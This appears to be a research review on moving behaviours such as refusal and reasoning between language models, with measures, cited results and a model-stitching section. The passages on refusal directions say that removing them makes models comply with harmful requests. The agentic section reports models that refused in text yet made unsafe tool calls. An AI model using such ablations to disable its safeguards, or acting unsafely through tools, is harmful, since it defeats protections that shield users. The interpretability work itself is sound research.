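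The smallest sufficient update also varies with the training method and the model. Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. When they trained the same 13 numbers on worked examples instead, accuracy reached only 83%. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models, and larger models needed fewer than smaller ones. In *Steer2Edit* (2026), rank-1 adapters trained on small datasets had little effect. A fair comparison between behaviours would have to hold the model, method and amount of data constant.

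Side effects show more directly how a behaviour connects to others. The most useful data come from *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026). The researchers steered about 50 behaviours at several strengths in each of three models and used another model to score the replies on 67 behaviours. In Gemma-3-4B, steering the model's initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering its detection of harmful intent changed only 9. Steering along random directions had almost no effect.

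Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, reduce such effects to a single number, which they call entanglement:

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)² over all unrelated tests)

Changes of +2, −2 and +10 points on three tests would give an entanglement of 6. Squaring the changes stops gains and losses from cancelling out and gives large changes more weight.

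The biological rule is hard to turn into a prediction because side effects depend on how the researcher intervenes. Siu and colleagues found that steering results varied with the combination of method, model and behaviour. In *Continuous Language Model Interpolation Yields Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation* (2025), Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis mixed low-rank weight updates instead of steering and found little entanglement between most of the text attributes they controlled.

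Many side effects also share a source. A single pattern, from terse to elaborate replies, accounted for about 64% of the variance in Ong and colleagues' results. Initiative might score highly mainly because it makes replies more elaborate, which counts as a change in many behaviours on the list.

Unlike protein binding, side effects need not be mutual. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that affected each other, 18–26% had effects in opposite directions. Side effects also show only what a behaviour influences, while circuit size shows what it depends on. A behaviour could have many side effects and a small circuit, or few side effects and a large one.

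Counting the later components that use a behaviour's signal comes closest to counting protein partners. But any component can influence every later one through the residual stream, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, so a literal count would mostly measure how early in the network the signal appears. A researcher therefore has to set a minimum strength for a connection to count. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) lists several methods for mapping which components can interact. Even a strong connection may be irrelevant to the behaviour. The four main components in Gao and colleagues' circuit for closing strings had 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit used 9 of them.

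Burch and colleagues had a similar problem with proteins. Their database gives each interaction a confidence score from 0 to 999, and they counted interactions that scored above 500. They then checked that cut-offs between 200 and 800 led to similar conclusions. A study of models could also test a range of cut-offs.

They also took their counts from *E. coli*, the host. The equivalent would be to measure connectivity in the target model, but this is impossible if the target lacks the behaviour. Measurements from the source may not be a good substitute. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) reports that the channels associated with mathematics, science and code generally overlapped more in LLaMA-2 models than in Qwen2.5 models.

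Of the four, side effects seem the most practical for a large study, because Ong and colleagues have already measured them for dozens of behaviours. Circuit size is a useful check because it measures dependence instead of influence. The rank of an update is the least suitable, because it doesn't distinguish a narrow behaviour from one the model could almost produce already.

### Measuring divergence and transfer

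To put numbers on the ladder from checkpoints to different architectures, a researcher can fit an alignment map and see how much it fails to explain. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Master Key Hypothesis*, run the same prompts through both models and reduce each model's activations to their main directions. They then choose the map W that makes ‖X_S W − X_T‖² as small as possible, where X_S and X_T are the reduced activations of source and target. They use the map to transfer behaviours, but the leftover error can also serve as a measure of divergence:

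D = ‖X_S W − X_T‖² / ‖X_T‖²

If the activations are centred on their average, D is 0 when the map predicts the target perfectly and 1 when it does no better than predicting the average every time. The researcher should calculate D on prompts that weren't used to fit the map, because with as many directions as prompts, a linear map can normally fit even unrelated activations exactly.

D ignores differences that the map can undo. If two models differed only by a rotation, D would be zero, even though a plain copy between them would fail. D is therefore a suitable measure only for transfers that use a map.

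Burch and colleagues measured divergence separately for each gene, because two species can have nearly identical versions of one protein and very different versions of another. A single D for a pair of models would not capture this kind of variation between behaviours. Calculating D on prompts that elicit the behaviour would be closer to measuring each gene separately. But if the researcher calculates D with the same map used for the transfer, a badly fitted map will both raise D and spoil the transfer, even when the models are similar. A measure that doesn't depend on the map, such as how often the two models predict different next words, would help detect this problem.

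A good geometric fit does not guarantee a transfer either. In *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (2026), a random rotation or reflection scored best on one measure of fit at 15 of 42 sites, yet its transfer was negative at every one of them. The score still had a 0.93 correlation with transfer within a narrower set of comparisons.

For transferability, the most useful measure is recovered lift. Ramp Labs' *PorTAL*, a method for moving task training between models from the research group of the finance software company Ramp, contrasts it with the more common measure, retention:

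recovered lift = (moved − base) / (native − base)

retention = moved / native

Base is the target's score before the transfer, moved is its score afterwards, and native is its score when someone trains the behaviour into it directly. Suppose these scores are 50, 60 and 90. The transfer gained 10 of a possible 40 points, so lift is 25%. Retention, the moved score divided by the native score, is 67%, but it would be 56% even if the transfer did nothing. Ramp Labs found a similar gap with one method, which scored about 86% on retention and 14% on lift.

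Lift can also measure the removal of a behaviour. If the target's own refusal direction cut refusals from 97% to zero and a transferred one cut them to 40%, the lift would be 59%.

Lift is only meaningful when direct training raises the score well above the base model's. On one set of mathematics problems, Balasubramanian and colleagues raised Qwen3-14B from 34.7% to 39.2% with a direction from a smaller model. The version with full further training scored only 27.9%, so the formula gives a lift of −66% even though the transfer improved the model.

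### An invented two-by-two test

These measures turn the biological prediction into a comparison of four numbers. The figures below, which are invented, show the recovered lift for a narrow behaviour and an entangled one, each moved to a similar target (near) and a very different one (far).

| Behaviour | Near | Far | Average | Drop from near to far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.875 | 0.15 |
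| Entangled | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.575 | 0.55 |

The main effect of connectivity is the difference between the two averages, 0.575 − 0.875 = −0.30. The entangled behaviour transfers worse overall, which both the complexity hypothesis and the balance hypothesis predict. The interaction is the difference between the two drops, 0.55 − 0.15 = 0.40. Moving to a distant target reduces the entangled behaviour's transfer much more, which only the complexity hypothesis predicts.

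If the entangled behaviour had instead scored 0.65 near and 0.50 far, its average would still be 0.575 and the main effect still −0.30. But both behaviours would lose 0.15 with distance, so the interaction would be zero, which would fit the balance hypothesis. In a model, the equivalent of too much protein is a signal so strong that it disrupts the layers that use it, even if the map translated it accurately. Ong and colleagues had to find, for each behaviour, a range of strengths at which the model still wrote coherent text.

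The experiment in which *E. coli* received extra copies of its own genes suggests a control for this. A researcher could add each direction to its source model at the same relative strength. Poor translation could not explain any damage to that model.

Two behaviours are far too few for a real test, because they will differ in many ways besides connectivity. Testing more prompts would make each lift more precise but would not remove those other differences. Moving Ong and colleagues' directions between models would supply about 50 behaviours, roughly as many as the 44 genes that Acar Kirit and colleagues tested, so it would probably miss a weak effect as well, especially an interaction, since interactions are harder to detect than main effects.

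### Switching on and supplying

The rival explanation is that switching on machinery the target already has is much easier than supplying machinery it lacks. This explanation does not involve connectivity.

Balasubramanian and colleagues make a similar distinction between latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, and absent ones, which need training. Their best evidence comes from two Gemma-2 models answering word problems without being told to reason step by step. A direction for step-by-step reasoning taken from the 2B model raised the 9B model's accuracy from 3.0% to 60.1%, while the 9B model's direction raised the 2B model's accuracy only from 5.8% to 9.5%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning had a similar effect, raising the 9B model's accuracy to 66.6% and the 2B model's to 13.3%.

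This is hard to explain with the complexity hypothesis. The behaviour and the pair of models were the same in both directions, so divergence should be about equal, and connectivity probably doesn't differ enough to explain such a gap. The targets clearly differed in how well they could already reason when asked.

Other work on reasoning supports this. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) argues that models acquire mechanisms for reasoning during their initial training on large amounts of text, and that later training teaches them when to use these mechanisms. According to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), later training cannot bring out a capability the model did not acquire in that initial stage.

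The distinction between latent and absent behaviours is not sharp, however. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. They found a direction in the base model Llama-3.1-8B that caused backtracking in a version trained to reason, but not in the base model. The base model had the representation but apparently lacked the circuits to act on it.

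A general ability to reason may not make every part of reasoning easy to switch on either. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) describes transferring directions for six reasoning habits, such as self-correction, into another model of similar size. Four of the directions had no detectable relation to how often the second model displayed the habit. The translation method may explain this, since it matched each token to its nearest neighbour.

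The explanation also becomes circular if every successful transfer counts as proof that the capability was latent, because then no result could refute it. Balasubramanian and colleagues at first classify capabilities by how much later training adds beyond prompting. But some mathematical reasoning that prompting did not bring out still transferred well, and they concede that their definitions are incomplete. A fair test would measure what the target model can do with good prompts before attempting any transfer.

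Refusal and arithmetic differ in both connectivity and existing machinery, so comparing them cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The other two cases in this table are the useful ones.

| | Target has the machinery | Target lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Refusal in a chat model | A fixed reply to an invented code word |
| Wide | Step-by-step reasoning in a model that reasons when asked | Arithmetic in a model that cannot do it |

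The reply to the code word should transfer better than step-by-step reasoning if connectivity matters most, and worse if existing machinery matters most. The reply would have to be transferred as a weight update or a run of layers, because a steering direction cannot add a response that the target has never learned. For a fair comparison, the reasoning should be transferred the same way.

Burch and colleagues studied only genes with a counterpart in *E. coli*, so the biological evidence covers only cases in which the target already has the machinery. Even in those cases the analogy is imperfect, because a foreign protein can compete with the host's own version for partners, whereas a steering direction usually acts through the target's own machinery.

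### Where the analogy fails

Engineers usually fit a translation map before moving a behaviour between models, and bacteria have nothing like it. The map removes some of the divergence in advance, so distance may seem to hinder transfer between models less than it would without the map. The map may also help some behaviours more than others, depending on the text used to fit it. Using the same map for every behaviour would at least make the comparison fair.

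Bacteria keep evolving after they acquire a gene. *How bacteria domesticate foreign DNA*, LMU Munich's account of research there, describes lineages in which a gene first disrupted its new host and later became useful to it. A transferred vector or adapter normally stays unchanged. Evolutionary model merging is a partial exception. *Mergenetic* (Minut, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) describes software that repeatedly combines existing models, using estimates of their performance to guide the search.

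An advantage of the lack of later selection is that a behaviour cannot lose connections through repeated transfer, as a mobile gene might. But researchers do some selecting themselves. Balasubramanian and colleagues, for example, searched for the best steering strength and number of directions on a separate set of problems. If researchers search harder when a behaviour is difficult to move, entangled behaviours will look more transferable than they are.

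Researchers choose where one behaviour ends and another begins, whereas a gene has a start and an end in the DNA. They could count reasoning, for example, as one behaviour or as six. The choice affects connectivity, because splitting "helpfulness" into ten listed behaviours could turn one side effect into ten. Burch and colleagues could count partners among proteins, which exist whether or not anyone lists them. A finding about connectivity in models would need to hold up when someone else draws up the list of behaviours.

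## How self-contained refusal and reasoning are inside one model

The expectation that refusal transfers more easily than reasoning rests on the assumption that few parts of a model take part in refusing and many take part in reasoning. Researchers can test this within a single model, without transferring anything. The results so far only partly support it. The signal that triggers a refusal is fairly narrow, but some of the signals that trigger reasoning are narrow too.

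### From one refusal direction to several

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared the activations of chat models on harmful and harmless requests. They found one direction that largely controlled refusal in each of 13 open models, with up to 72 billion parameters. The models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers removed this direction. Adding more of it made them refuse harmless requests too, and Gemma 7B answered a question about the health benefits of yoga by saying that yoga could be dangerous.

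Removing the refusal direction and measuring the effect on other abilities gives a rough idea of how closely they are connected. In the largest model of each of five families, removing it changed scores on tests of general knowledge, school science and arithmetic word problems by at most 1.5 points, and some scores rose. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. That test covers conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss. These results fit Ong and colleagues' finding that steering the detection of harmful intent changed few other behaviours, although exam scores would not reflect many changes in tone or caution.

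Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of comparing average activations. Their directions did about 40% less harm to TruthfulQA scores, so part of the drop found with the original method probably came from an imprecise direction and had little to do with refusal itself.

They also found that a model has more than one such direction. In Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, whole cones of directions control refusal:

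r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

The base directions are perpendicular, so two directions can both control refusal and still have a cosine similarity of zero. The cones had up to five dimensions, and within the Qwen family larger models seemed to support more dimensions.

Perpendicular directions can still affect each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of a pair, the other often became weaker in later layers, because the layers in between mix them. They therefore looked for directions where removing one leaves the others unchanged at every layer. They found several that influenced refusal, though each additional one tended to have a weaker effect, and concluded that refusal involves several separate mechanisms.

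In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) collected eleven sets of prompts that models decline for safety and other reasons, including requests for harmful help, tasks beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for these sets typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular.

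Adding any of the eleven directions nevertheless had almost the same effect. Gemma refused at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of those it should answer. The directions differed mainly in how they made Gemma word its refusals. One taken from prompts that treat the model as a person made it stress that it was not human, while one taken from incomplete requests made it reply that it did not understand. Refusal rates this close to 100% left little room for the directions to differ, but the two rates also rose together when the directions were added at lower strengths.

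Joad and colleagues explain this using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The eleven directions shared a small core of features, and each kind of refusal added some of its own. The safety direction does not account for all refusals, since removing it still left refusal rates of roughly 30–50% on the prompts unrelated to safety.

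### Counting the connections that refusal uses

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) come closest to counting the parts of a model that refusal interacts with. They treated a model as a network of attention heads and feed-forward blocks (the parts of a layer that process each token separately), with a connection wherever one component's output feeds into a later one.

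They ran each model with and without a refusal vector and estimated how much every connection contributed to the difference. Then they looked for a small set of connections C that could carry the effect while all the others kept their unsteered values. They scored each set by its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is how strongly the model prefers the steered reply's next token over the unsteered one, M is steering through all connections, and ∅ is steering through none. Suppose full steering moves m from −4 to 6, and steering through C alone moves it from −4 to 4.5. The faithfulness of C is then 8.5/10, or 85%, which is the paper's threshold.

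| Model | Connections from the steered layer onwards | Needed for 85% of the effect | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 8,790 | 900 | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 124,441 | 13,500 | 11% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 195,865 | 16,100 | 8% |

Random sets of connections twice as large carried less than 10% of the effect, so the selected connections matter. The vector mostly changes what attention copies from one token to another, and hardly changes which tokens it copies from. When Cheng and colleagues held all attention weights at their unsteered values, steering became only 8.83% less effective.

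Cheng and colleagues compared refusal vectors from three training methods in the Gemma and Llama models. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits shared about 90% or more of their connections, and each vector worked well through the circuits found for the others. This agrees with Joad and colleagues' finding that different directions act like one control, but is harder to reconcile with the separate mechanisms that Wollschläger and colleagues reported. Both results could be right if the usual methods all find the same main route, because Cheng and colleagues did not test directions chosen for their independence.

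A share of about 10% makes refusal fairly narrow, but it is hard to say how narrow because there seems to be no similar count for reasoning. The absolute number is also large compared with the 9 connections in Gao and colleagues' circuit for closing a string, although those models were trained to be sparse. More importantly, the count starts at the layer where the vector enters, so it leaves out everything the model does earlier to work out what the user is asking for.

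### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Recognising a harmful request can draw on almost anything a model knows, while the decision whether to refuse is close to a yes or no. For example, a model has to know something about operating systems to tell that "How do I kill a child process?" is a question about programming and not a threat. Other requests require knowledge of chemistry, law or slang.

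Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent harmfulness and refusal at different places in the prompt. They looked at activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some formatting tokens. When a model mistakenly accepted a harmful request, the activations at the end of the instruction resembled those for other harmful requests, but the activations at the end of the prompt resembled those for requests the model accepts. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern.

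The researchers also tried to separate recognising harm from deciding to refuse by intervening on the model. They gave it a harmless instruction, then asked it to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the instruction could cause harm. Adding a harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No", which they took to mean that the model still judged the instruction harmless.

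The second result is weaker evidence than the first. In a post of the same title on the forum LessWrong, a reader pointed out that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work shallowly, by making words with a refusing sense more likely. If so, the direction could push the model towards "No" whatever its judgement, and the answer would be little evidence of that judgement. The harmfulness result does not have this problem, because the answer changed to an affirmative one.

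Better support for the separation comes from cases in which a model still recognises a request as harmful but fails to refuse it. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests leaves its internal signal of harmfulness largely unchanged. They used that signal to build a detector. On harmful prompts that rely on persuasion, the detector reached 75% accuracy in a Qwen2 model, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to spot unsafe text.

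According to the LessWrong post, the harmfulness direction can vary between categories of risk, while the refusal direction is more consistent. One would expect this if many kinds of recognition feed into one decision. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that ties the two directions together to make safety training more robust, so how closely recognition and refusal are linked depends partly on how a model was trained.

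### Refusing for safety and refusing for lack of knowledge

Models also refuse when they don't know the answer. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts to compare these refusals with safety refusals. In each set, one prompt asks about something fictional or unsupported, one asks for something unsafe, and the other two are answerable versions of these. They tested three chat models and a version of each that they had trained to refuse for both reasons.

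For each kind of refusal they calculated the average difference between the refused prompts and their answerable versions. At the layer where the two resulting directions agreed best, their cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models. Son, Kim and colleagues also split each direction into a common part, with a length of 0.92 to 0.95, and a remainder of 0.32 to 0.39. These lengths are not separate evidence, because they follow from the cosine. If two vectors of length 1 have cosine c, the part of each that lies along the line halfway between them has length:

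√((1 + c) / 2)

For c = 0.70 this gives 0.92, and for c = 0.79 it gives 0.95.

The overlap looks less even when a classifier trained on one kind of refusal is tested on the other. A classifier trained to separate unsafe prompts from their safe versions also separated unanswerable prompts from answerable ones, with 80–86% accuracy. A classifier trained on the unanswerable prompts was only 58–63% accurate on the unsafe ones, where guessing would give 50%. Son, Kim and colleagues suggest that safety refusals rely more on the shared signal, while refusals for lack of knowledge depend more on judging whether the question has an answer.

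The prompts may explain some of this asymmetry. Many of the unanswerable ones name a person or thing that does not exist, so a classifier could learn to detect unfamiliar names. It would then do well on other unanswerable prompts, where the measured accuracy was 95–96%, and poorly on unsafe prompts about real people. If so, the asymmetry would reflect whether the model recognises a name more than how it decides to refuse.

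Son, Kim and colleagues describe refusal as "commit-then-specify". The model first commits to refusing and then, in its last few layers, produces the features of a particular reason. In those layers, the shared direction makes words such as "sorry" more likely, and the difference between the two directions separates words about availability from words about law and privacy. This seems to conflict with the finding that models recognise harm before they decide whether to refuse, but the model may work out the reason earlier and only put it into words in the last layers. That reading fits the classifiers' asymmetry, which was already visible in early layers.

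### Refusing in text and refusing to act

A model that works as an agent can do harm through the software tools it controls, whatever it writes. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusal carries over from text to actions. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request came in three versions: an ordinary chat message, a prompt with tools (such as one for wire transfers), and a prompt with tools and added pressure to comply. They used fixed rules to check every tool call for 20 forbidden actions, such as retrieving protected data or skipping a required authorisation.

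Their main measure counts only the requests that a model refused in text:

divergence = unsafe tool calls on requests refused in text / requests refused in text

Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in text. When given tools, and without added pressure, it made an unsafe tool call on about 150 of those 289, a divergence of 52%.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in text | Divergence | AUC | Unsafe calls prevented by restoring the signal |
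|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 0.81 | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 0.76 | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 0.86 | 13% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 0.79 | 90% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% | 0.77 | 34% |

A model can have a low divergence and still act unsafely. Command-R-7B used a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but all of those calls were unsafe. The prompts with tools were also worded differently from the chat messages, so it is unclear from this study how much of the gap comes from the tools themselves.

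Gupta and colleagues then measured how strongly each model's refusal direction was active. This signal was weaker when tools were available in four of the five models, all except Llama. In all five, a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. The AUC in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that led to an unsafe call had a weaker signal than a randomly chosen prompt that did not, so 0.5 is chance. Since they calculated the direction from harmful and harmless requests, it may partly track whether the model recognises harm. Prompts that look less harmful to the model would then produce both a weaker signal and more unsafe calls.

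Restoring the signal to its level in the matching chat prompt tests whether the weak signal causes the unsafe calls. This prevented only 13–34% of the unsafe calls in four models. It prevented 90% in Gemma, which had made unsafe calls on just 13% of the prompts. Most of the prevented calls were avoided because the model stopped using any tool, and 80–96% of the calls the models still made were unsafe. The direction therefore influences whether a model calls a tool more than whether the call is safe.

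The direction's role in text also differed between model families. Removing it lowered the refusal rate in Command-R, Mistral and Llama but raised it in Qwen and Gemma. This differs sharply from what Arditi and colleagues found, though the choice of directions may partly explain why. They accepted a direction only if removing it barely changed the model's output on harmless prompts. At the layers used here, only Command-R's direction passed that check, so removing the direction in the other four models may have disrupted much more than refusal.

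A single model's refusal direction can depend on whether the model has tools. Gupta and colleagues calculated the direction with and without tools, and the cosine similarity between the two was 0.74 to 0.80 in Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, but only 0.39 in Command-R and 0.21 in Llama. An experimenter who moves a direction calculated from chat messages may therefore move only the part of refusal that governs text.

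### Bringing out reasoning in a base model

A base model has had only its initial training on large amounts of text. A reasoning model has had further training to work through a problem at length before answering. If the further training builds new mechanisms throughout the network, a small intervention in the base model should not reproduce its effects.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* tests this on nine pairs of models. The researchers sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's working into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or setting a smaller goal, and trained a steering vector in the base model for each kind. They built a hybrid in which the base model writes the answer while the reasoning model processes the same text. When the two models predict different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determine which kind of step is due,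 and the hybrid adds the matching vector to the base model. The score, calculated like recovered lift, is the share of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model that the hybrid closes.

The results depended on how the reasoning model had learned to reason. Four of the models had learned by reinforcement learning, and their hybrids recovered 76% of the gap on average across three sets of mathematics problems. Another four had learned by distillation from a stronger model, and their hybrids recovered about 8% on average. The paper gives 11% for distilled models, but its results average 11% only if the ninth model, which had both kinds of training, is included.

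The clearest comparison involves two reasoning models that started from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Reasoning model | Problems | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model's score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-32B (reinforcement learning) | School word problems | 69.5 | 95.5 | 97.2 | 94% |
| ORZ-32B | Competition problems | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
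| R1-Distill-32B (distillation) | School word problems | 69.4 | 78.4 | 97.6 | 32% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Competition problems | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |

The two reasoning models reached almost the same accuracy, yet a few vectors brought out much more of one model's reasoning than of the other's. The researchers suggest this is because reinforcement learning rewards a model's own attempts and so builds on what it can already do, while distillation makes it imitate steps it may not be capable of. They concede that their vectors might capture the effects of distillation badly. Under either explanation, a single connectivity score for "reasoning" makes little sense without stating how the model learned it.

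The vectors mattered. In the two pairs used for controls, replacing the vectors with random directions made the hybrid worse than the base model, and choosing the kind of step at random cut recovery from about 77% to 20–28%. In the pairs trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrid steered only about 5–12% of tokens.

However, the intervention is much larger than the number of vectors suggests, because a complete reasoning model runs alongside the base model and determines when to use each vector. The experiment shows that the base model can carry out many of the steps when the reasoning model coordinates them. The 7B and 32B hybrids trained by reinforcement learning recovered 88–94% of the gap on school word problems but only 49–60% on the two harder sets.

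In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) froze a model's weights and used reinforcement learning to train only a fixed vector added at one layer, without using a second model. Earlier work had shown that a set of such vectors, one for each layer, could match full fine-tuning. Sinii and colleagues tested what a single vector could do in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using six mathematics benchmarks.

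In the Qwen model, a vector added at the last layer closed more than half the gap to full training. No later layer can process such a vector, so it can only make some words more likely. It mainly made the model begin its answer with "To", as in "To find the total, we first...". When Sinii and colleagues supplied that word without using the vector, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. The equivalent word in Llama was "Step", but the last-layer vector closed only a modest part of the gap in that model.

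Some of the gain from full training may come from steadier word choice rather than better reasoning. No single-layer vector matched the full set when the models picked each word at random according to its probability, but several did when the models always took the most likely word. Sinii and colleagues think that a single vector finds the right mechanism but cannot make the model's choices certain enough.

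A vector one layer earlier raised accuracy further. Even this simple trigger relied on different components in each model. In Qwen it worked mainly through the final layer's feed-forward block and largely bypassed attention. In Llama, no single attention head accounted for the part of the effect that passed through attention, which suggests that several heads contributed together.

These results resemble those from small weight updates, such as Ward, Riechers and Shai's rank-1 adapters and the 13 parameters that Morris and colleagues trained. Reasoning habits can also be steered individually. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) reports vectors that strengthen or weaken backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing examples in two distilled reasoning models. Most of these habits had distinct directions, so each may be about as easy to trigger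 as refusal.

A direction can trigger a behaviour only in a model that already has it. Ward, Lin and colleagues found a backtracking direction in the base model Llama-3.1-8B and calculated another from the reasoning model, but neither made the base model backtrack. This fits the hybrid experiment, in which the same base model closed almost none of the gap to its distilled version.

### Facts that a switch cannot supply

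The smallest of these interventions cannot add much knowledge. Its 13 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, hold 208 bits. A birthday, chosen from 365 days, takes about 8.5 bits, so the 13 numbers could store at most 24 unrelated birthdays. If they can raise accuracy on word problems by 15 points, nearly all the knowledge and skill involved must already be in the model.

In its simplest form, a steering vector adds the same thing to a model's activations whichever person the question is about, although its thousands of numbers could in principle hold more. The model's own weights therefore have to produce a different answer for each name. Similarly, weakening a model's tendency to refuse by admitting that it does not know someone's birthday would presumably make it give a date, but the date would be a guess.

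A fact stored in a model may have little connection to the rest of its behaviour. One person's birthday, for example, probably affects very little else the model does, but no switch can bring it out if the model never learned it.

### Where the work happens

Counting connections for reasoning as Cheng and colleagues did for refusal could make reasoning look narrower than refusal, because the count covers one token at a time. The last-layer vector in Qwen passes through no further layers, so a count that starts there would find almost no connections. It would miss the later computation, when the word "To" that the vector produces goes back into the model as input and the whole network works on the problem.

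Refusal and reasoning seem to differ mainly in when the model does most of the work. Before refusing, a model has to understand the request, and once it has decided, it usually only needs to apologise and give a reason. A model needs to do very little to start reasoning and does most of the work afterwards. This would explain why both behaviours have simple triggers, even though only refusal has a reputation for being simple.

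In text, the signal that decides whether a model refuses is self-contained, with about a tenth of the later connections carrying most of its effect. The evidence that refusing to use a tool is self-contained is much weaker, and recognising what to refuse is probably spread widely through the model. Moving a refusal direction to another architecture, as in Bosco and Srinivasan's experiments, transfers only the signal, so the target model must already be able to recognise what to refuse.

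Reasoning is often thought to be entangled with the rest of the model, which is plausible but largely unmeasured. Existing experiments show that it takes little to start reasoning in a model already capable of it, but not how much of the network the reasoning then uses. Removing refusal has little effect on arithmetic, which shows only that arithmetic does not depend on refusal. Finding out whether refusal or reasoning is more entangled would require counting the parts of the network each one uses, by the same method, from reading the prompt to the last word of the answer.

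## Joining the layers of two models

Unlike the studies of refusal and reasoning within one model, model stitching tests directly whether one network can use what another has computed.

### How a stitch works

An experimenter runs a text or image through the source model up to a chosen layer and converts the activations with a small trained map. The late layers of the target model then finish the computation. Both models stay frozen, so training changes only the map. If f is the source, g the target and T the map, the stitched model is:

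h(x) = g_late(T(f_early(x)))

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, score the result by comparing it with the target on its own:

stitching penalty = loss of h − loss of g

If the target misclassifies 5% of images and the stitched model misclassifies 7%, the penalty is 2 percentage points. A negative penalty would mean the source's early layers work better in the target than its own early layers do.

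The map has to be simple, because a powerful one could learn the task itself, regardless of what the source model had computed. For transformers, the map is usually affine, T(a) = aP + b. It multiplies each token's activations by a matrix P and adds a constant vector b. For convolutional image networks, a 1×1 convolution does the same at each position in the image. Bansal and colleagues checked that their maps were simple enough by stitching an untrained network into a trained one. The penalty was high, especially when the untrained network supplied many of the layers.

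*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) distinguishes two ways of training the map. Task loss matching adjusts T until the stitched model gives the right answers y. Direct matching ignores the answers and brings the converted activations as close as possible to the ones the target would have computed from the same input:

task loss matching: minimise the average of loss(h(x), y)

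direct matching: minimise the average of ‖T(f_early(x)) − g_early(x)‖

### Stitches that work for the wrong reason

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015 by joining pairs of image classifiers, including some with different architectures and some trained on different datasets. Bansal and colleagues later trained copies of one network from different random starting points on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Joining two copies at any layer added no more than about 3 percentage points of error. Joining a network trained with labels to one trained without them added at most 5 points.

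Bansal and colleagues took this as support for what they call the "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which successful networks all learn roughly the same internal representations. The name refers to Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike. They also found that early layers from a network that was wider, trained longer or trained on more data could improve a weaker target.

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found a reason to doubt this interpretation. They joined every block of layers in 16 small image networks to every block in the others, whereas Bansal and colleagues had joined only corresponding blocks. A source layer worked well with almost any target layer at an earlier relative depth, even a much earlier one. They had expected each source layer to work with one or two target layers at a similar depth.

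One explanation is that late layers keep more detail about the image than researchers had assumed. The other, which Hernandez and colleagues call hacking, is that the map produces activations that are unlike any the target normally computes but still lead to the right answer. They compared the activations from both kinds of training with the expected ones, but the differences were too small and inconsistent to show which explanation is right.

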